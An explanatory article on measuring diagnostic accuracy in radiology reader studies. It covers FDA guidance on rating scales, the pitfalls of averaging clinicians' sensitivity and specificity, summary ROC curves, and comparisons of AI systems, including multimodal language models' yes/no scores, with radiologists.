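The FDA recommends that readers use conventional medical reporting for a lesion's location and extent and for the patient's management. It says ROC endpoints "may support" a finer scale, such as one with 7 or 100 points, but it sets no minimum number of levels and doesn't say whether 7 or 100 is better. It also recommends training readers on the scale, especially if clinicians don't normally use it, with normal and abnormal cases that are not part of the test. It doesn't recommend telling them to spread their answers across the scale.

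The FDA also recommends that companies plot the actual curves, report both parametric (fitted) and non-parametric (empirical) analyses where possible, and check how well each method fits the data. These steps would expose several of the problems described in earlier sections. In the colonography study, reporting both analyses would have put the conflicting areas for reader 2 side by side. Only four of the 51 studies that Dendumrongsup and colleagues reviewed showed the observed points, but most of the 51 appeared before or soon after the first version of the guidance and were not necessarily intended for the FDA.

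The FDA also warns that readers may change their behavior when disease is more common than usual or when no patient's care depends on their answers. It raises another concern about studies in which readers give an answer, immediately see the software's marks and then revise their answer. Because they know help is coming, they may report too little at first, which exaggerates the software's benefit. Four of the 34 studies in Zhao and colleagues' review used this design. A rating scale does little to prevent the problem, since readers can give a low score at first as easily as they can withhold a yes.

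### Whether regulators endorse ratings for yes-or-no tasks

Researchers sometimes justify a confidence scale by citing regulators. Dendumrongsup and colleagues wrote that regulatory bodies often require reader studies with the AUC as the primary outcome, and Halligan's team chose the AUC for their 2006 trial because they wanted US approval. That trial came six years before the first version of the FDA's guidance, so we can't infer from the guidance what the FDA expected then. For the period since, "recommend" is more accurate than "require," though a company that wants to avoid a dispute may treat a recommendation as a requirement.

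*Evaluating Imaging and Computer-aided Detection and Diagnosis Devices at the FDA* (Gallas, Chan and colleagues, 2012) reports on a workshop about methods for reader studies. According to the commentary *Evaluation of computer aided detection devices*, the workshop brought together clinicians, academics, companies and government agencies in Rockville, Maryland, on July 14, 2010. The FDA had published a draft of its guidance in October 2009 but had not yet issued the final version. The workshop was meant to gather information on the state of the science and help participants reach consensus on study designs and statistics. Because the report records a discussion, it carries less regulatory weight than the guidance, which is itself only advice.

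The FDA recommends an ROC measure for software that helps clinicians detect polyps or nodules, and its guidance makes no exception for findings that clinicians report as present or absent. But the guidance recommends collecting a confidence rating in addition to a clinical decision, so it doesn't support a study that collects only a score from 0 to 100 and derives sensitivity from it afterward. It also presents no evidence that ratings are valid for detection. A researcher can cite the guidance to show that a design is acceptable for a submission, but needs other evidence that an increase in the area under the ROC curve matters for patients.

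Making the AUC the primary endpoint can also reward a change that no patient would notice. Suppose the reader in the five-level example uses AI and makes the same yes-or-no decisions, but more accurately grades the cases called negative, so that the AUC within that group rises from 0.71 to 0.85. By the formula for informative ratings, the total AUC rises by 0.34 × 0.88 × 0.14, or about 0.04. That is close to the average change in the studies that Dendumrongsup and colleagues reviewed, yet the reader would recall the same people. The secondary endpoint would show this, because sensitivity and specificity would not change.

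The guidance addresses how software affects clinicians' performance. Its usual control is the same kind of reading without the device, and the FDA covers the performance of software on its own in a separate document. The guidance therefore offers little support for using readers' ratings to decide whether an AI system alone is better than a clinician.

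## Comparing an AI system's curve with clinicians' yes-or-no decisions

An AI system working alone usually gives each case a score, so researchers can try every threshold and draw its whole ROC curve. A clinician who answers yes or no has only one operating point. Comparing the system with a single clinician is simple. If the clinician's point lies above the AI system's curve, the clinician found more disease than the system would have found at the same specificity. The comparison is harder when a study has many clinicians with different thresholds and the researchers want one result for the group.

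If clinicians gave ratings, each of them would also have a curve to compare with the AI system's. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer complain that researchers now "shoehorn" rating scales into tasks that clinicians report as yes or no, such as finding lung nodules. They call the scales biologically implausible and unfamiliar to readers, and they doubt that the results apply to clinical practice. Nodules are a weak example of this implausibility, because the seven readers studied by Gur's group rated about a third of nodule cases between 11% and 89%. The complaint that regulators have tacitly endorsed the practice also overstates the FDA's position, since the FDA recommends a clinical decision as well as a rating.

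Oakden-Rayner and Palmer also object that many researchers who collect yes-or-no answers average the readers' sensitivities and specificities separately, then plot the result as a typical clinician. They cite a 2020 review in which at least 70% of studies comparing clinicians with AI reported such averages or measures derived from them.

### Two readers on one curve

Suppose two readers are equally skilled and work at different points on the same equal-spread normal curve, which has an area of 0.90.

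| | FPF | TPF |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reader | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Lenient reader | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Average of the two readers | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| Their shared curve at the average FPF | 0.225 | 0.85 |

The average of the two readers' points is the midpoint of the straight line between them. The curve bulges above that line, so the average falls below the curve. An AI system with the same curve as the readers would therefore appear to catch 10 more of every 100 diseased patients than the readers do on average. An equal-spread curve through the average point has an AUC of only 0.85, so even a system with an AUC of 0.87 would seem better than these readers.

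The error from averaging grows as the readers' thresholds get further apart, so it is largest in studies that mix cautious and lenient readers. If the two readers had FPFs of 0.10 and 0.20 on the same curve, their average point would fall only 0.01 below it.

The average point fairly summarizes the service patients receive if a clinic assigns each of them at random to one of the two readers in the table. In that case, 75% of diseased patients will get a yes, and so will 22.5% of healthy ones. Replacing both readers with an AI system that has the same curve as they do and one fixed threshold would then find more disease with no more false alarms. The gain would come from using a single threshold, so the clinic could get it without AI if the two readers agreed on one. The average point still understates the readers' ability to tell diseased patients from healthy ones.

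### How a summary ROC curve works

Researchers who combine published studies of a diagnostic test have a similar problem, because each study may report a single sensitivity and specificity at its own threshold. They often fit a summary ROC (SROC) curve through these points. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer propose doing the same with readers, treating each reader as a separate study.

The software needs four counts for each reader: diseased cases called positive and negative, and healthy cases called positive and negative. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer used a model by Holling and colleagues that gives every curve the form

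TPF = FPF^θ

Here θ lies between 0 and 1 for a reader who does better than chance, and a smaller value means a higher curve. The area under the curve is 1/(1 + θ). One operating point is enough to calculate θ, which is ln(TPF)/ln(FPF). θ is 0.19 for the strict reader above and 0.07 for the lenient one. Their mean gives an area of 0.89, close to the true 0.90.

With more readers, the analyst must decide how to model the differences between them. A fixed-effects model assumes a single source of variation, the choice of readers. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer prefer a random-effects model, which allows for further variation, for example because readers are inconsistent or see different cases. The analysis produces a summary curve, the area under it, and a confidence interval that depends on the number of both readers and cases.

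The method was applied to well-known studies of AI systems published between 2017 and 2020. The results illustrate how the method works but are weak evidence about AI today.

| Task | Clinicians | AUC of the AI system | SROC area for clinicians (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a skin lesion needs a biopsy | 22 dermatologists | 0.94 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) |
| Finding any abnormality on knee MRI | Radiologists and orthopedic surgeons | 0.937 | 0.953 (0.937–0.969) |
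| Finding pneumonia on chest radiographs | 4 radiologists | 0.77 | 0.73 (0.66–0.83) |

The skin cancer result changed most. In the original study, the average dermatologist's point fell inside the AI system's curve, which suggested that the system was better. With the summary curve, the dermatologists came out ahead. According to Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, only four of the 22 dermatologists were worse than the supposed average.

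For pneumonia, the average point was already close to the summary curve, but the reanalysis cast doubt on the original researchers' claim that their system was significantly better than the radiologists. They had based that claim on the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct. With four readers and about 60 cases of pneumonia, the interval for the area under the radiologists' curve easily includes the system's 0.77. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer conclude that the evidence for a difference was not compelling.

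They also reanalyzed a mammography study in which each radiologist read a different set of cases, and a skin cancer study in which 301 readers each judged 28 images. In both studies, the point for the readers' average sensitivity and average specificity fell below the summary curve.

### Differences between readers and one reader's trade-off

A summary curve is fitted to points from different clinicians, so it doesn't show how one clinician's results would change if they became stricter or more lenient. In the model that Oakden-Rayner and Palmer used, the data determine only the curve's height, and the formula fixes its shape.

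Neither that shape nor the equal-spread curve fits all the data from earlier sections. The observer from the 1989 study gave ratings, so there are four operating points for one person. If the formula describes that person's trade-off, all four should give the same area. From the strictest threshold to the most lenient, the areas are 0.83, 0.89, 0.87 and 0.87, which vary much less than the areas from the equal-spread curve. But the formula is less accurate than the equal-spread curve for the radiologists who had to reduce their recall rate. From their median point with no limit, it predicts a TPF of 0.67 at an FPF of 0.05, while the equal-spread curve predicts 0.53 and the observed median was 0.55.

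The choice of curve matters because the area under it covers thresholds that no reader used. In *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) had a full curve for an AI system but only one average operating point for the radiologists in each of two mammogram collections, EMBED from the United States and CSAW-CC from Sweden. They drew the radiologists' curve by assuming that it had the same kind of asymmetry as the AI system's. They justify this by arguing that radiologists and AI use the same images and that published AI curves resemble those of human readers.

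The next table compares their areas with those from other methods. In each row, all the areas for radiologists come from the same yes-or-no decisions.

| | EMBED | CSAW-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 0.763 | 0.66 |
| Radiologists' specificity | 0.768 | 0.89 |
| Area from the binary formula | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Area with TPF = FPF^θ | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Area with an equal-spread normal curve | 0.85 | 0.88 |
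| Area with the AI system's curve shape | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| AUC of the AI system | 0.79 | 0.91 |

In EMBED, the binary formula ranks the AI system slightly above the radiologists because giving only yes-or-no answers lowers the radiologists' measured area. That ranking is wrong at the thresholds the radiologists used. The system had a sensitivity of 0.723 at a specificity of 0.70, and the radiologists were better on both measures.

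The three smooth curves give almost the same result for EMBED, where sensitivity and specificity are nearly equal. For CSAW-CC, where the radiologists were stricter, the results differ by up to 0.04. The dermatologists' lead in the skin cancer reanalysis was 0.03, so a different assumption about the curve might have removed it. The reanalysis is good evidence that the original average was misleading, but weaker evidence that the dermatologists were better than the AI system.

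Chappell, Raab and Wardlaw (2009) warn that many meta-analyses have too little data to estimate an SROC curve reliably and that the model may not suit the data. In those cases, they suggest, it may be more appropriate to summarize the true and false positive rates separately, which is the practice Oakden-Rayner and Palmer criticize. This advice plausibly applies to a reader study with four radiologists. *Properties of the summary receiver operating characteristic (SROC) curve* adds that the area under the curve depends on how much accuracy varies between studies as well as on overall accuracy. A mixed group of readers could therefore have a different area from a uniform group with the same overall accuracy.

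*The partial area under the summary ROC curve* proposes measuring the area under only part of the curve. This remedy, already suggested for single readers, can also limit extrapolation here. For a comparison with AI, researchers would have to apply the same limits to the system's curve, and preferably choose them before seeing the results.

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer also had to estimate most of the readers' sensitivities and specificities by eye from published graphs, because only the study with 301 readers supplied the raw data. Errors in these estimates are probably a smaller problem than the shape of the curve. For a reader with a false positive fraction of 0.05, misreading a true positive fraction of 0.88 as 0.90 changes the area under the curve from 0.96 to 0.97, and such errors should partly cancel across 22 readers.

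### Readers who see the same cases

Treating readers as separate studies can make the confidence interval too narrow. Separate studies have different patients, but the readers in a reader study often interpret the same ones. If the sample happens to contain unusually easy cancers, every reader's measured sensitivity will be too high. The readers will still agree with one another, so an interval based on the spread among them won't reflect this error.

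Suppose ten equally skilled readers each have a sensitivity of 0.80 on the same 50 diseased cases. The sampling variance of one reader's sensitivity is 0.80 × 0.20 / 50 = 0.0032. If that variance is v, and the covariance between two readers' sensitivities is c, the variance of the average over r readers is

v/r + (r − 1) × c/r

With a correlation of 0.5 between readers, the covariance c is 0.0016 and the standard error of the average is 0.042. Treating the readers as independent would give 0.018. An SROC model that treats readers as separate studies also wrongly assumes independence, so the dermatologists' narrow interval of 0.96 to 0.98 probably understates the uncertainty.

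Gallas, Pennello and Myers published a method in 2007 for analyzing the variance of binary answers in reader studies. It accounts for the sampling of both readers and cases. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer mention it but say such extensions to binary data have not been widely used. Software for reader studies now includes related tools. The *MRMCaov for R User Guide* describes a model with separate covariances for one reader using two tests, two readers using the same test, and two readers using different tests, and lists the 2007 estimator as an option for the empirical AUC.

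These methods give a more realistic margin of error, but they don't change the average. If averaging strict and lenient readers gives a point below their curve, even a correctly calculated confidence interval will surround an estimate that understates their skill.

CheXNeXt's developers, who introduced the AI system for chest radiographs in 2018, instead fitted a constrained spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, through the radiologists' points and calculated the area under it. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer object that the spline assumes a symmetrical curve, which they consider uncommon for readers in clinical practice, and that the developers estimated uncertainty by resampling the cases but not the readers. Both objections are reasonable, but their own method also assumes a shape, though a different one, and it handles variation between readers better than variation in the cases those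 readers share.

### Matching the AI system to each reader

Researchers can compare the AI system with each reader separately, without drawing a curve for the readers. They find the threshold at which the system has the same specificity as the reader on the same cases, and compare the two sensitivities. They then average the differences across readers.

The order of these steps affects the result. In the example with the strict and lenient readers, an AI system with the same curve would match each reader exactly, so the average difference would be zero. Averaging the readers first and then matching the system to their average specificity would make the system appear to lead by 10 percentage points. The PI-CAI prostate study compared its AI system with the readers' average operating point, so averaging may account for part of the system's lead at matched specificity.

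*Beyond Size and Growth* (2025), a study of lung cancer screening, used rating data to compare an AI system with individual radiologists. The researchers drew a curve for each of the 12 radiologists who had annotated at least 15 cancer cases, then drew the AI system's curve for the same patients and scans. This removes differences caused by some radiologists having easier cases than others. The researchers caution that the six Lung-RADS classes make the estimated areas under the curves uncertain.

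The same advantage can look larger or smaller depending on whether an AI system is matched to a reader on sensitivity or specificity. Suppose the system has an equal-spread curve with an area of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for the two readers. At the lenient reader's specificity, it would find about 2 more of every 100 diseased patients. At the lenient reader's sensitivity, it would clear about 7 more of every 100 healthy patients. Reporting both comparisons shows the trade-off.

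Researchers usually choose the matching threshold after seeing the test results, but a hospital has to set it beforehand, and the system's specificity may be different with new patients. Matching is therefore a good way to compare diagnostic ability at thresholds clinicians use, but it predicts less reliably how the system will perform once installed.

### When AI decides which cases a radiologist sees

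Whole curves are more useful when AI changes the radiologist's work. Mastrianni and colleagues model two such arrangements. In a rule-out arrangement, the AI system dismisses low-scoring cases and the radiologist reads the rest. In a rule-in arrangement, the system calls high-scoring cases positive without waiting for the radiologist.

They assume that a hospital uses a purchased AI system at a fixed threshold, because buyers cannot adjust it freely to get the best combined result, but they let the radiologist's threshold vary along a curve. To calculate combined operating points from real data, they had to assume that radiologists would keep their old threshold after the AI system removed some cases. They call this "an unlikely assumption", since radiologists change their thresholds as disease becomes more or less common.

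A simulated rule-out system with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.50 lowered the radiologists' sensitivity in EMBED from 0.763 to 0.697 and raised their specificity from 0.768 to 0.882. To judge whether this is an improvement, we need to know what their sensitivity would have been if they had reached the new specificity by becoming stricter without AI. The equal-spread curve predicts 0.60, which would make the gain from AI about 0.09. The curve with TPF = FPF^θ predicts 0.67, which would make the gain only 0.02. We can't tell from the radiologists' yes-or-no answers which curve is right.

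Ratings would help here if they show how radiologists would behave at a stricter threshold. In the third collection in the same paper, from Radboud University in the Netherlands, twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and gave both a recall decision and a likelihood of malignancy from 0 to 100. With these ratings, Mastrianni and colleagues could draw the curve of one typical radiologist without basing its shape on the AI system's curve. The empirical area under the radiologist's curve was 0.934 and the fitted area was 0.921.

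The ratings also gave a better measure of how closely the radiologist and the AI system agreed. Their agreement matters because, in the theory, a rule-out system works better when the two agree more about diseased cases and less about healthy ones. Mastrianni and colleagues call the correlations from the other two collections rough, because the radiologists' answers there were coarse.

### Giving radiologists the AI system's scale

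Some researchers have tried to make the comparison equal by asking radiologists for probabilities. *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI* (Arzamasov, Vasilev and colleagues, 2023) tested 204 radiologists from 11 countries on chest images and mammograms. The AI systems gave scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The researchers thought radiologists would struggle to state an exact probability, so they offered five answers from "definitely without pathology" to "definitely with pathology" and converted them to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

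The conversion makes the two sets of answers look alike, but it doesn't change an individual reader's ROC curve, which depends only on the order of the ratings. It also doesn't show that three out of four cases rated 0.75 have disease.

The overall AUC was 0.96 for radiologists and 0.87 for AI. The researchers drew the radiologists' curve from the median of all the readers' scores for each case, so the 0.96 doesn't describe an average radiologist. Taking a median across many readers removes individual mistakes, so a panel can be more accurate than its typical member. The researchers combined the AI systems' scores too, but there were only eight systems and at most four for any type of image. They also excluded cases that most readers had marked "undefined", and they didn't account for variation between radiologists.

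The scale also left the radiologists' decisions uncertain. For fluorography, a type of chest X-ray used in screening, counting a median score of 4 or 5 as positive gave a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.98. Counting a 3 ("undefined") as positive too raised sensitivity to 1.00 and lowered specificity to 0.82. The researchers chose the cutoff with the highest Youden's index, but no radiologist had said whether "undefined" meant the patient needed further tests.

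*AI-Based CXR First Reading* (Vasilev, Vladzymyrskyy and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of chest radiographs that used a confidence scale in one part and yes-or-no answers in the other. In the laboratory, 160 radiologists rated 73 cases on a four-level probability scale. Their median scores had an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the AI system. In the clinic, the researchers used software to classify radiologists' written reports on 4,752 cases as normal or abnormal. With those reports as the reference standard, the AI system's AUC was 0.84.

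Experts then reviewed 378 of the clinical cases and found that the radiologists had a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.92. The binary formula gives an area of 0.89 for these values, well below the laboratory figure of 0.97. But the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity in the laboratory were 0.90 and 0.95, which give a binary area of 0.925. More than half of the apparent fall therefore comes from replacing ratings with yes-or-no answers. The rest is hard to interpret, because the laboratory results came from a panel and the experts mainly reviewed cases on which the AI system and the radiologist had disagreed.

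### AI models that answer yes or no

Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, can answer a clinical question with yes or no instead of a score. Like clinicians' decisions, these answers give a single point rather than a curve, but researchers can often get a score from the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no".

Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, compared the two kinds of answer from the same models. Before such a model writes a word, it calculates a probability for every word or word fragment it could write next. The researchers took the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and calculated

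score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

A model that always writes the likelier of the two words writes "yes" when this score is above 0.5. Moving this threshold let the researchers draw an ROC curve without retraining the model. They chose a new threshold on one set of images and tested it on another. The table shows three results on chest radiographs for MedGemma-27B, a model adapted for medicine. A positive answer for "no finding" means the radiograph is normal.

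| Question | Default sensitivity | Default specificity | Default binary area | Adjusted sensitivity | Adjusted specificity | Adjusted binary area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.945 | 0.696 | 0.82 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.80 | 0.850 | 0.792 | 0.82 |
| Support devices | 0.994 | 0.108 | 0.55 | 0.740 | 0.819 | 0.78 |

In its yes-or-no answers, the model called every normal radiograph abnormal, but its scores for the same question had an AUC of 0.921. It ranked the images well, but its default threshold of 0.5 was far too high, and the researchers lowered it to 0.005. The result at the default threshold is still the right one for a doctor who sees only the model's yes or no, while the AUC shows what a developer could gain by changing the threshold.

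Scores didn't help on every task. On a set of eye images for detecting glaucoma, the same model had an AUC of 0.494, so no threshold would have made it useful. *SUP-MIMIC* (2026) reported a milder threshold problem in a test of clinical diagnosis, where all the models leaned toward calling patients healthy. Lowering the threshold on GPT-4o's confidence raised the share of sick patients it identified from 52% to 65%.

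Asking a model to state its confidence in words or numbers is closer to giving a clinician a rating scale. Wienholt and colleagues also had the models write a probability. MedGemma-27B's written probabilities averaged an AUC of 0.743 across the chest radiograph findings, compared with 0.819 for the score calculated from "yes" and "no". The calculated score was significantly better on five of the six image sets. A written rating can therefore contain less information than the model had available when it chose between yes and no.

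The confidence that a model states can also be nearly useless, as Haupt, Weiß and colleagues found in *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (2026). They asked three older models whether children's wrist radiographs showed a fracture and how confident they were, from 0 to 100. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. When the researchers combined each answer with its confidence, the three models' AUCs were between 0.488 and 0.518, no better than guessing.

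This is weak evidence about confidence scales in general, because the models' yes-or-no answers were also close to chance. The researchers' formula may also have misrepresented GPT-4o, because it treated a "no" with low confidence as a sign that a fracture was fairly likely. GPT-4o usually gave high numbers with "yes" and low numbers with "no", so its numbers may have been probabilities of a fracture. If so, a "no" with a confidence of 10 meant that a fracture was unlikely, but the formula would give it a score of 0.90.

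Some studies use the AUC for a different purpose. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) uses it to measure how often a model gives a higher probability to a correct answer than to an incorrect one, and warns that this "is not a diagnostic AUROC" (another name for the AUC). This measure shows whether users can tell from the probabilities which answers to trust. Because it doesn't show how well the model separates diseased patients from healthy ones, it isn't comparable to a radiologist's ROC area.

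Mixing answer formats can distort comparisons between AI models as well. Khovanova, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative accuracy study of multimodal LLMs, VLM and agent-based framework*, tested nine systems on 83 chest radiographs, 38 of which showed lung nodules. Seven systems gave yes-or-no answers and two gave probabilities. They analyzed the two groups separately but listed all nine AUCs in one table. For the seven yes-or-no systems, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The best of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an AUC of 0.625, while BiomedCLIP, which gave probabilities, had 0.743. If BiomedCLIP's probabilities had been converted to yes-or-no answers at its best threshold, its AUC would have been 0.713, so the answer format explains only about a quarter of its lead.

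Even when an AI model and a clinician use the same scale and have similar AUCs, their yes-or-no decisions can differ. In *Evaluation of large language models for PI-RADS score extraction*, GPT-4o and radiologists assigned PI-RADS categories from the same written reports of prostate MRI scans. GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.85, and a radiologist in specialist training had 0.86. With categories 4 and 5 counted as positive, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 55%, compared with 87% and 82% for the radiologist. If every patient in category 4 or 5 were offered a biopsy, about 45 of every 100 patients without significant cancer would be offered one based on GPT-4o's categories, compared with about 18 based on the radiologist's.
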